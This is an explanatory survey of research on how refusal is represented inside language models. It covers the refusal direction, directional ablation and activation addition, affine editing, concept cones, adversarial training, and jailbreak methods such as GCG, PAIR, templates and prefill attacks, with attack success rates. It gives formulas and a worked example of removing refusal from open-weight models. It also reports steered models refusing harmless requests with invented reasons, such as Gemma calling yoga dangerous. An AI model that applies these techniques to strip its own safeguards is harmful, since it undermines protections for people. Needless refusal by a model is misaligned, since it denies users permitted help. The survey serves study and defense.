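# Attacks and defenses built on a partial mechanistic understanding of refusal in language models

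## Refusal, jailbreaks and what can be changed inside a model

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, typically those for harmful help. A commercial chatbot asked to plan a phishing campaign, for example, usually replies with a short apology. Users have looked for ways around refusal from the start. In 2024, interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, reported that much of this behavior depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Later work has identified a few more directions. The 2024 finding also gave the researchers a way to switch refusal off, and others have since used it, or related ideas, to make refusal harder to remove.

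These attacks and defenses all rely on a partial explanation of refusal. It identifies some causes but does not show that they are the only ones, or how the model computes them.

### From request to reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a chat model, the software first wraps the user's request in a template, whose marker tokens show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers that represents the token at the input to the first layer.

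From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper behind the 2024 finding, write one layer as two additions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

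Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for the token at position $i as it enters layer $l$. The formula omits normalization and the encoding of word order. The attention component (Attn) takes information from that token and the ones before it, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each component adds its output to the vector and passes on the sum. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value for a token at a given layer is that token's activation.

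Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. This also makes interventions easy to define. An activation is a vector with several thousand dimensions, so an experimenter can add another vector to it, or subtract its component along some direction, and then run the remaining layers on the result.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Refusals by Gemma 2B, a small Google model, generally begin with "I", as in "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues found that the probability of "I" as the first token separates harmful from harmless requests well enough to serve as an estimate of refusal. This estimate takes little compute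 because the model doesn't have to generate a reply.

### How a model learns to refuse

Models learn to refuse mostly in a late stage of training, after they have learned to predict text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, describes two kinds of data for this training. Demonstrations pair harmful requests with the replies the developer wants, and the model learns to imitate those replies. Preference comparisons pair a harmless reply with a harmful one and label the harmless one as better. Reinforcement learning, or a related method, then makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of reply. Developers also mix in ordinary helpful conversations, because a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and every defense risks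 causing it.

Refusal training takes little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a model often answers about 95% of toxic prompts safely when about 5% of its fine-tuning examples are refusals. Needing so little data may be a bad sign. Shah and colleagues point to evidence that this kind of training has a shallow effect, mostly on the first few tokens of the reply.

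In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models by three methods (imitation, imitation with written-out reasoning, and preference optimization) and found that the method changed how the model computes refusal internally. An explanation of refusal in one model may therefore fit another poorly.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 away from a choice between complying and refusing. The reward for a reply is $r = h \cdot s$, a helpfulness score times a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer earns no reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer, or a refusal that offers alternatives, can still earn some. The models in which Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction all predate this change.

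### Four places to attack

A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. An adversary can act at four levels, each requiring a different kind of access. In the table, a hosted model is one that runs on the provider's servers and that users reach over the internet.

| Level | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Hosted model | Open weights |
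|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The words of the request | A chat window or programming interface | Yes | Yes |
| Input embeddings | The vectors that enter the first layer, which need not correspond to any real token | The ability to feed the model vectors in place of text | No | Yes |
| Activations | The residual stream, partway through the computation | Control over the running model | No | Yes |
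| Weights | The model's parameters, through further training or direct editing | A copy of the weights, or a fine-tuning service | Only where the provider sells fine-tuning | Yes |

Anyone who holds the weights has white-box access and can reach all four levels. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) groups the lower three as "model tampering" and notes that leaked models are exposed too. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of such attacks, has just two groups, weight space and representation space, and places embedding attacks in the second. Attacks on activations and weights also overlap, because some weight edits have exactly the same effect as intervening on the activations at every run. The term "activation-level attack" covers both these edits and the interventions themselves.

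Hosted models are less secure than their column in the table suggests. Shah and colleagues note that where a provider sells fine-tuning, even a dataset that seems benign can remove safeguards, and that attack strings found on open models have worked on closed ones. Still, the provider of a hosted model has defenses besides refusal. It can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, limit how often a customer queries the model and close accounts. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an open release, by contrast, reaches every kind of actor at once, with no way to exclude any of them.

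Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship filters with an open model, but a user who runs the model can trivially turn them off. The developer also can't recall the model. OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found the update excessively sycophantic, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b because other people have copies of the weights. The only protection that stays with an open model is whatever training has put into the weights, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning can undo that too. The realistic aim is to make removal difficult. It is currently easy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the safeguards of open-weight models "much easier to remove" than those of closed ones.

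Most tests of a defense include text-based attacks, and four kinds are common. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of tokens that defeats refusal when added after a harmful request. It guides the search with the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input would change the output. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies. Hand-written templates put the request in a role or scenario that people have found to work. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) stress in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that open-weight models support this natively.

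### Counting successes

Papers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the attacked model complied. The rate depends heavily on the model. Arditi and colleagues report results on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, hand-written templates succeeded 0.1% of the time, PAIR 7.5% and GCG 34.5%. Against the Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 28.4%, 58.0% and 79.5%, and Qwen complied with 7.0% of the requests without any attack. A defense tested on Llama 2 against only the templates would therefore have seemed to work even if it had no effect.

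The rate also depends on the judge, which is nearly always a program. The crudest kind looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts any reply without them as compliance. Arditi and colleagues paired this score with a second one, from a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, because the two sometimes disagree. One of their altered models gave evidence that the Earth is round when asked for proof that it is flat. Another answered a request for bomb-making instructions with something close to a bath bomb recipe. A third opened with a refusal but then gave the harmful outline anyway. Phrase matching wrongly counts the first two replies as jailbreaks and the third as a refusal.

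Judges built on language models do better, though they disagree with people often enough to matter. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six automated judges on the same human-labeled replies. On a set of 400, the best judge matched the human verdict 92.3% of the time, and HarmBench's own classifier, the source of the attack success rates above, matched it 88.3% of the time. A second set of 330 replies was harder to judge because it contained no outright refusals. On that set, the judge from another popular benchmark, JailbreakBench, had a precision of 64.7%, so people had marked about a third of the jailbreaks it counted as failures. A gap of a few points in attack success rate between two papers that used different judges therefore means very little.

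A defense can score perfectly by wrecking the model, because a model that produces gibberish complies with nothing. A careful judge, such as the one in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), marks incoherent replies as failed attacks, which is correct as a measure of harm but doesn't account for the damage to the model. Che and colleagues saw something similar when they tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge, a problem related to refusal. Two of the methods cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge from 0.70 to 0.25 and 0.28, about what guessing would give. Their scores on a test of open-ended answers also fell, from 0.78 to 0.13 and 0.12, and the models struggled to write fluent text. A low attack success rate should therefore be reported with a measure of general ability and a count of refusals on harmless requests. This matters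 especially for circuit breakers, a defense that deliberately makes harmful output break down.

### Training against the worst case

The standard remedy for attacks on neural networks is adversarial training: search for inputs that make the model fail, train it to behave well on them, and repeat. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, state the general form, which they credit to work by Mądry and colleagues. For $N$ training examples it reads:

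$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta\in T(x_i)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Each training example pairs an input $x_i$, here a harmful request, with the output $y_i$ that the model $f_\theta$ should give, here a refusal. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from $y_i$. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks, from a set $T(x_i)$ of allowed perturbations, the $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that worst-case loss on average. The choice of $T$ matters a great deal because the model trains only against perturbations in the set, with no guarantee of robustness to any others.

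The inner search for attacks is manageable for images, because the attacker can change every pixel slightly and the gradient shows in which direction. In text, the attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens, far more than there are particles in the known universe, a comparison that Che and colleagues make. A step along the gradient usually lands between embeddings, where there is no token, so GCG uses the gradient only to choose which substitutions to try. Adversarial training needs a steady supply of fresh attacks, and according to Xhonneux and colleagues, a single GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

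Even then, nobody knows whether the search has found the worst case. Shah and colleagues repeat the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's observation that, for text, it is unclear how to check that a model is robust. Even for images, where searching is easy, the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

Adversarial training can instead run its inner search on embeddings or activations, which, unlike text, can be changed in small steps. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker move each token's embedding within a small radius, and found that producing an adversarial example took less than a hundredth of the computation needed by an earlier method built on GCG. No user could type most of these perturbations, so whether the resulting robustness carries over to real prompts has to be tested. A model that trains only on harmful requests can also learn to refuse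 everything, so the earlier method needed an extra loss term that rewards good answers to ordinary requests.

This kind of search uses no knowledge of how refusal works and follows whichever direction raises the loss fastest. Researchers who already know one direction that weakens refusal might skip the search or aim it better, and an attacker who has read the same papers can use that direction too. The question is what attacks and defenses can be built on this partial explanation of refusal.

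## The refusal direction and the experiments behind it

The account of refusal behind these attacks and defenses comes from Arditi and colleagues, who ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. In each of the 13 models they studied, removing one such difference vector from the activations suppressed most refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

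### Finding the vector

The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The harmful ones came from collections built to test safety training and asked for things like phishing ideas or a computer virus. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and asked for things like a Memorial Day speech or the benefits of going to college. The researchers recorded activations at the template tokens that follow each request, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun its reply.

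Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)}$ be the mean activation on harmful prompts at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$ the mean on harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector is

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

The difference vector points from the average activation on harmless requests to the average on harmful ones, and its length is the distance between them. Averaging cancels most of what varies from request to request within a set. The vector still includes whatever differs consistently between the two sets, even if the model doesn't use that difference to decide whether to refuse.

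Each combination of layer and template token gives a different vector. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 32 layers and five template tokens after the request make 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by trying each one on a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They measured its effect by $P_{\text{refusal}}$, the estimate of refusal from the reply's first token, converted to log-odds:

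$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A score of zero means even odds.

They picked the vector whose removal lowered this score the most on harmful requests. Adding the vector also had to raise the average score on harmless requests above zero, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last layers because a direction found there might only represent the word "I", and removing it would block the usual opening of an apology without affecting the decision to refuse.

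Some vectors qualified by a small margin. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, adding the chosen vector brought the average score on harmless requests to 7.7, which corresponds to near-certain refusal. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the score reached only 0.13, which corresponds to barely above even odds of refusal.

### Removing it and adding it

Directional ablation removes from an activation $\mathbf{x}$ its component along the chosen direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the vector $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1, the operation is

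$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Activation addition uses the vector at its full length:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

Suppose that activations had only two dimensions, with a harmful mean of (4, 5) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). Their difference is $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that a harmful request produces the activation (7, 1). Its component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, so ablation subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves (4, −3). The new component is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Ablation doesn't change the part of the activation perpendicular to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

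A harmless request produces the activation (2, 1), whose component is 2. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ gives (5, 5), with a component of 7. That is above the harmful average of 6.4, so the model should now refuse.

Subtracting $\mathbf{r}$ also suppresses refusal. In the example, it takes the harmful activation to (4, −3), just as ablation does. But it takes the harmless activation to (−1, −3), whose component along $\mathbf{r}$ is −3, far below the harmless average of 1.4. Ablation would have moved that component only from 2 to 0. In real models, Arditi and colleagues likewise found that subtraction suppressed refusal about as well as ablation but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

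"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" ablates the direction at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could write it back into the residual stream. The paper adds the direction only at the layer it came from. It also proves that a certain weight edit is exactly equivalent to ablation, so every result for one holds for the other.

### Results in 13 models

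The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had trained refusal by imitation and others by preference optimization. For the main test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of which they had used to compute or choose the vector.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablation sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies across the models. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests, often with invented reasons. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and declined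 to list verbs in the present continuous because that would be "illegal and unethical".

Ablation otherwise did little damage, lowering scores on most tests of general ability by less than 1% on average. One exception was Qwen 7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. All 13 models also lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories, where a refusal or correction may be the right answer. When Llama 3 was asked why the government lies about alien ships, the original model's answer rejected the premise, while the ablated model's answer listed possible motives for a cover-up.

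Ablation also did more than block certain words, since the ablated Llama 3 could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to. When asked which of five requests it should reject, it named the same three as the original model, but its explanations were muddled. For instance, it said it should reject a request to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail because that was "a factual question". These are single examples, but they suggest that the model could still tell which requests it was supposed to refuse.

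### Llama 2 and its system prompt

The results on HarmBench's 159 requests are less uniform. By the benchmark's rules, each model runs with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. Arditi and colleagues also tested without it, since anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. The attack success rates after ablation were:

| Model | With default system prompt | Without |
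|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Differences in the wording of the system prompts don't seem to explain the gap between the models. Llama 2's prompt contains lengthy instructions to give safe and ethical answers, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to Qwen 7B, the success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%. They then tried 12 different system prompts on both 7-billion-parameter models. The success rate averaged 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. Llama 2 seems to respond more to system prompts in general, and the researchers did not determine why.

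The system prompt's effect hardly matters to an attacker with the weights, who can leave the prompt out, but it matters a good deal for explaining refusal. Ablation had removed the direction from every layer and every token, so the system prompt lowered the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 79.9% to 22.6% without using that direction. Not every failed attack is a refusal, since HarmBench's judge also rejects replies that are useless or off topic. Still, a drop of 57 points suggests that Llama 2 has another way to produce refusals, which requests without a system prompt did not trigger.

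### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Strictly, "necessary" would mean that no model refuses without it, and Llama 2 with its system prompt is a counterexample. The ablation results do show that most refusals of bare requests like those tested depend on this direction. Refusals may also depend on other directions. Removing a different one might work equally well, and later papers found several that affect refusal.

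"Sufficient" also needs qualifying. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ at one layer produces a refusal only because the later layers turn it into one, and the experiment does not show how. The researchers also added the vector at every token, including those within the request, although they had measured it only at the template tokens after the request. So adding the vector can trigger refusal, but harmful requests may normally trigger it somewhat differently.

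The procedure is also somewhat circular, because the researchers tested each candidate, kept the one that best suppressed refusal, and then reported that it suppresses refusal. The separate test requests partly address this concern. A vector that suppressed refusal on the 64 validation requests by luck would have failed on 200 new ones, and these vectors worked. The effect is therefore real and extends to new requests of the same general kind.

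Testing the chosen vector on new requests can't show that it is the only one that works, or that the model itself computes the difference between two averages. The search was also designed to report only the best of 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling their work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

The experiments also cannot distinguish a direction that represents "this request is harmful" from one that represents "refuse this request". Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, and the researchers filtered exceptions out of their validation and test data.

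### What the direction represents and what produces it

Arditi and colleagues write that the direction might represent harm or danger, or might have no simple interpretation. Gemma's statement about the dangers of yoga is consistent with the direction representing harm, but a model trained to explain its refusals might produce the same statement even if the direction represents something else. The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Prompts about phishing and college differ in topic as well as harmfulness. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that, in one small model, directions computed from harmful and harmless prompts on matching topics had no effect on refusal.

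Finding out when the direction appears in training can help show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues took the directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to refuse. As in the chat models, the base models' activations aligned with the direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. The researchers concluded that refusal training uses a representation the base model already has.

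Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published intermediate training stages. He computed a difference-in-means vector in both the base model and the finished chat model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.155. That is about twice what he would expect by chance, but low enough to mean that training after the base model built most of the direction.

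The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A base model's harmful and harmless activations can differ along the chat model's direction even if they differ far more along another, and the two findings also come from different models. Still, detecting a direction in a base model is weak evidence that the model uses it.

Reblitz-Richardson also traced which parts of OLMo-3 write the refusal signal at the last template token before the reply. Each layer's attention component has several heads that work in parallel. The most important head supplied 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution, and it took 67 heads to account for 80%. The MLPs wrote 38% of the total signal. A single direction can control refusal even though dozens of components produce it, so finding the direction falls far short of finding the mechanism that determines whether the model refuses.

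To find out what information refusal depends on, he swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. In OLMo-3, refusal responded mainly to a signal of harm and made little use of the broader moral information that the model used to judge right and wrong. Refusals in Llama 3.1 8B drew on moral content much more widely. Removing the direction from Llama also cut its accuracy on 48 moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. Subtracting averages can therefore pick up different information in different models, even if the result is called the refusal direction in each.

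### Newer and larger models

The models tested in the 2024 paper are now old. Tests on later models mostly find a direction that affects refusal, but removing it doesn't always reduce refusal as much as it did in the older ones.

When Reblitz-Richardson removed a single direction, refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1. He edited the weights of just one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction everywhere. Part of Llama's remaining refusal may therefore come from the layers he did not edit.

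In a further test on OLMo-3, removing the direction from the activations at one layer, instead of editing the weights, changed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests. In 33 of those cases, the model went from complying to refusing. Five random directions of the same size changed no decisions. The direction clearly matters at that point in the computation, but removing it doesn't simply reduce refusal.

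Reasoning models complicate the account further because they write out a chain of thought before answering, so the decision to refuse no longer has to be made by the end of the prompt. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four of these models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated up to five chains of thought and up to five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed much more than answers that shared only the prompt, so the written reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

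In a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model complied. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, whereas the 2024 models' scores had barely fallen. Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

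Reblitz-Richardson also tested one of the four, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and got a more negative result. A direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and one from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. A direction averaged over the whole chain removed 88%, but only by making the model incoherent. Neither study found a direction that turned refusal on and off as cleanly as the one in the 2024 paper. The size of the effect in this model is uncertain because the two studies used different requests and scored the replies differently.

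Size alone doesn't seem to make a model resistant to direction removal. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports that removing one direction from a 320-billion-parameter model lowered refusal by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven benchmarks, although refusals in a few categories of content persisted. Removing a random direction had no effect. Newer releases aren't consistently more resistant either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that, after direction-based removal, the newer model kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one.

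### Models without attention

All 13 original models were transformers, which use attention to move information between tokens. Some newer designs instead process text in order and carry a running summary forward. If refusal depended on attention, the direction should be absent from those models.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) describes an early test that ablated the direction in a model from the RWKV family, which has no attention. The model produced gibberish because ablation sets the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to zero, while the average harmless activation can have a nonzero component. In the two-dimensional example above, it is 1.4. When Marshall and colleagues moved the component to the harmless average instead, the model wrote coherent text and complied.

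Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether a refusal direction found in a transformer still works when transferred to a model with a different architecture. They ran both models on the same prompts and computed the rotation that best aligned one set of activations with the other. A rotation can't stretch the space, so the fit has little freedom to create a refusal direction that isn't there. They then rotated Llama 3.1's direction into the other model and removed it. As a control, they did the same with a random direction. The table gives the attack success rates for both directions. Zamba2 combines attention layers with Mamba-type layers, and they tested each kind separately.

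| Model | Before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba (no attention) | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 (no attention) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon-Mamba result is the most convincing because the imported direction worked about as well as the model's own (41.5%), while removing a random direction had no effect. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction made the model comply with about a third of requests. Only one safety-trained version each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2 was available, so it is still unclear how typical they are.

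Bosco and Srinivasan also found that it matters where researchers measure the direction. Arditi and colleagues averaged the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan compared this with averaging only what a single layer adds to it. They used each version to strengthen refusal against a jailbreak, applied at the same place in the model and with the same strength. In Falcon-Mamba, the single-layer version cut attack success to 6%, while the residual-stream version left it at 100% and made the text incoherent. In Mistral 7B, a transformer, the figures were 23% and 48% respectively. The residual-stream version worked in Falcon-Mamba at low strengths, but only within a narrow range. A weak or destructive result in a new model may therefore mean that researchers measured the direction in the wrong place rather than that the model has none.

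## What the single-direction account leaves out

Arditi and colleagues write that "a one-dimensional subspace" mediates refusal, meaning a line through the origin, the point where every number in the activation is zero. Later papers have corrected this description, finding that the origin is often a poor stand-in for "no refusal" and that more than one line can mediate refusal. Other work has questioned whether the direction represents harm at all.

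### Where zero lies

As the RWKV test by Marshall and colleagues showed, zero is not always a neutral value for the component along the refusal direction. They therefore measure from a reference point $\mathbf{v}_0$, so that the amount of refusal in an activation $\mathbf{v}$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2} - \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}_0}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

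The second term is a constant, and a linear function plus a constant is called affine. If the reference point is the harmless average $\boldsymbol{\nu}$, then $\alpha$ is 0 for the average harmless activation and 1 for the average harmful one. Their intervention, affine concept editing, replaces whatever value the activation had with a chosen one:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{v}) + \hat{\mathbf{r}}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\nu}) + \alpha\mathbf{r}$$

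In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average component was 1.4 for harmless requests and 6.4 for harmful ones. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ moves the harmless request from 2 to 7 and the harmful one from 5 to 10, so the result still depends on the request. Affine editing moves both to 1.4 when $\alpha$ is 0, and both to 6.4 when $\alpha$ is 1.

Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten models. In Llama 3 8B, refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests were much closer than under plain addition, but they matched closely only when the edit went somewhat beyond the two averages. In some models, no method fully controlled refusal. A more thorough technique for erasing a concept didn't improve the results and often made them worse.

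Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, ran into the same problem when zeroing the component significantly reduced performance, so they set it to its average on harmless requests instead. In their histograms, harmless requests do not center near zero in Llama 3 8B but come noticeably closer to it in Gemma 2B. They suggest this may be why Arditi and colleagues reported no such damage. It can't be the whole reason, because Arditi and colleagues also ablated Llama 3 8B and its general ability barely suffered. It may also matter that Arditi and colleagues removed the same vector at every layer, while Yu and colleagues computed a separate vector for each layer.

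This correction keeps the single direction but changes how to interpret a failed ablation. If the model writes gibberish after the ablation, the direction may still be the right one.

### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge to the idea of a single direction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, instead of computing one by subtracting averages. The adjustment had three goals: removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

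The difference-in-means vector is a good direction but not the best one, since the trained vector suppressed refusal about as well and did less damage. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the trained vector lowered it only to 51.4.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that work. They trained a set of perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ so that every mixture of them with non-negative weights would control refusal:

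$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

They call this region a concept cone. With two vectors, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The weights can't be negative because a vector that strengthens refusal would weaken it when reversed.

To test each cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew, and in the Qwen2.5 family this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, a fifth dimension brought no further gain.

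Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because later layers may link them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ are representationally independent if ablating one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer $l$ under study:

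$$\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}\big) = \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\boldsymbol{\mu})}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}\big), \qquad \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \boldsymbol{\mu}\big) = \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\boldsymbol{\lambda})}, \boldsymbol{\mu}\big)$$

They penalized departures from this condition during training, so it holds only approximately. Several directions met it and still suppressed refusal far better than random vectors, although each new one tended to work less well than the earlier ones. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once suppressed more refusal, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means vector. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

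Gradient descent might find directions that never matter in ordinary use. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized text suffixes to reduce the first independent direction, and succeeded, so text can affect that direction. But they trained all the directions toward the same target replies, which they produced by intervening on the difference-in-means vector. The directions may therefore be different ways of producing the same outcome, a limitation they partly acknowledge.

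The cone is also consistent with a decision that depends on a single number. Suppose a model refuses whenever two components of its activation add up to more than 7, and a harmful request produces (5, 5). The sum is 10, so the model refuses. Ablating either component leaves a sum of 5, and ablating any direction between the two leaves 5 or less, so the model complies. Ablating any direction in this two-dimensional cone suppresses refusal, and ablating one component doesn't change the other, yet the decision depends only on the sum. The experiments show that many directions affect refusal, but later layers could combine them in this way.

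### Eleven kinds of refusal
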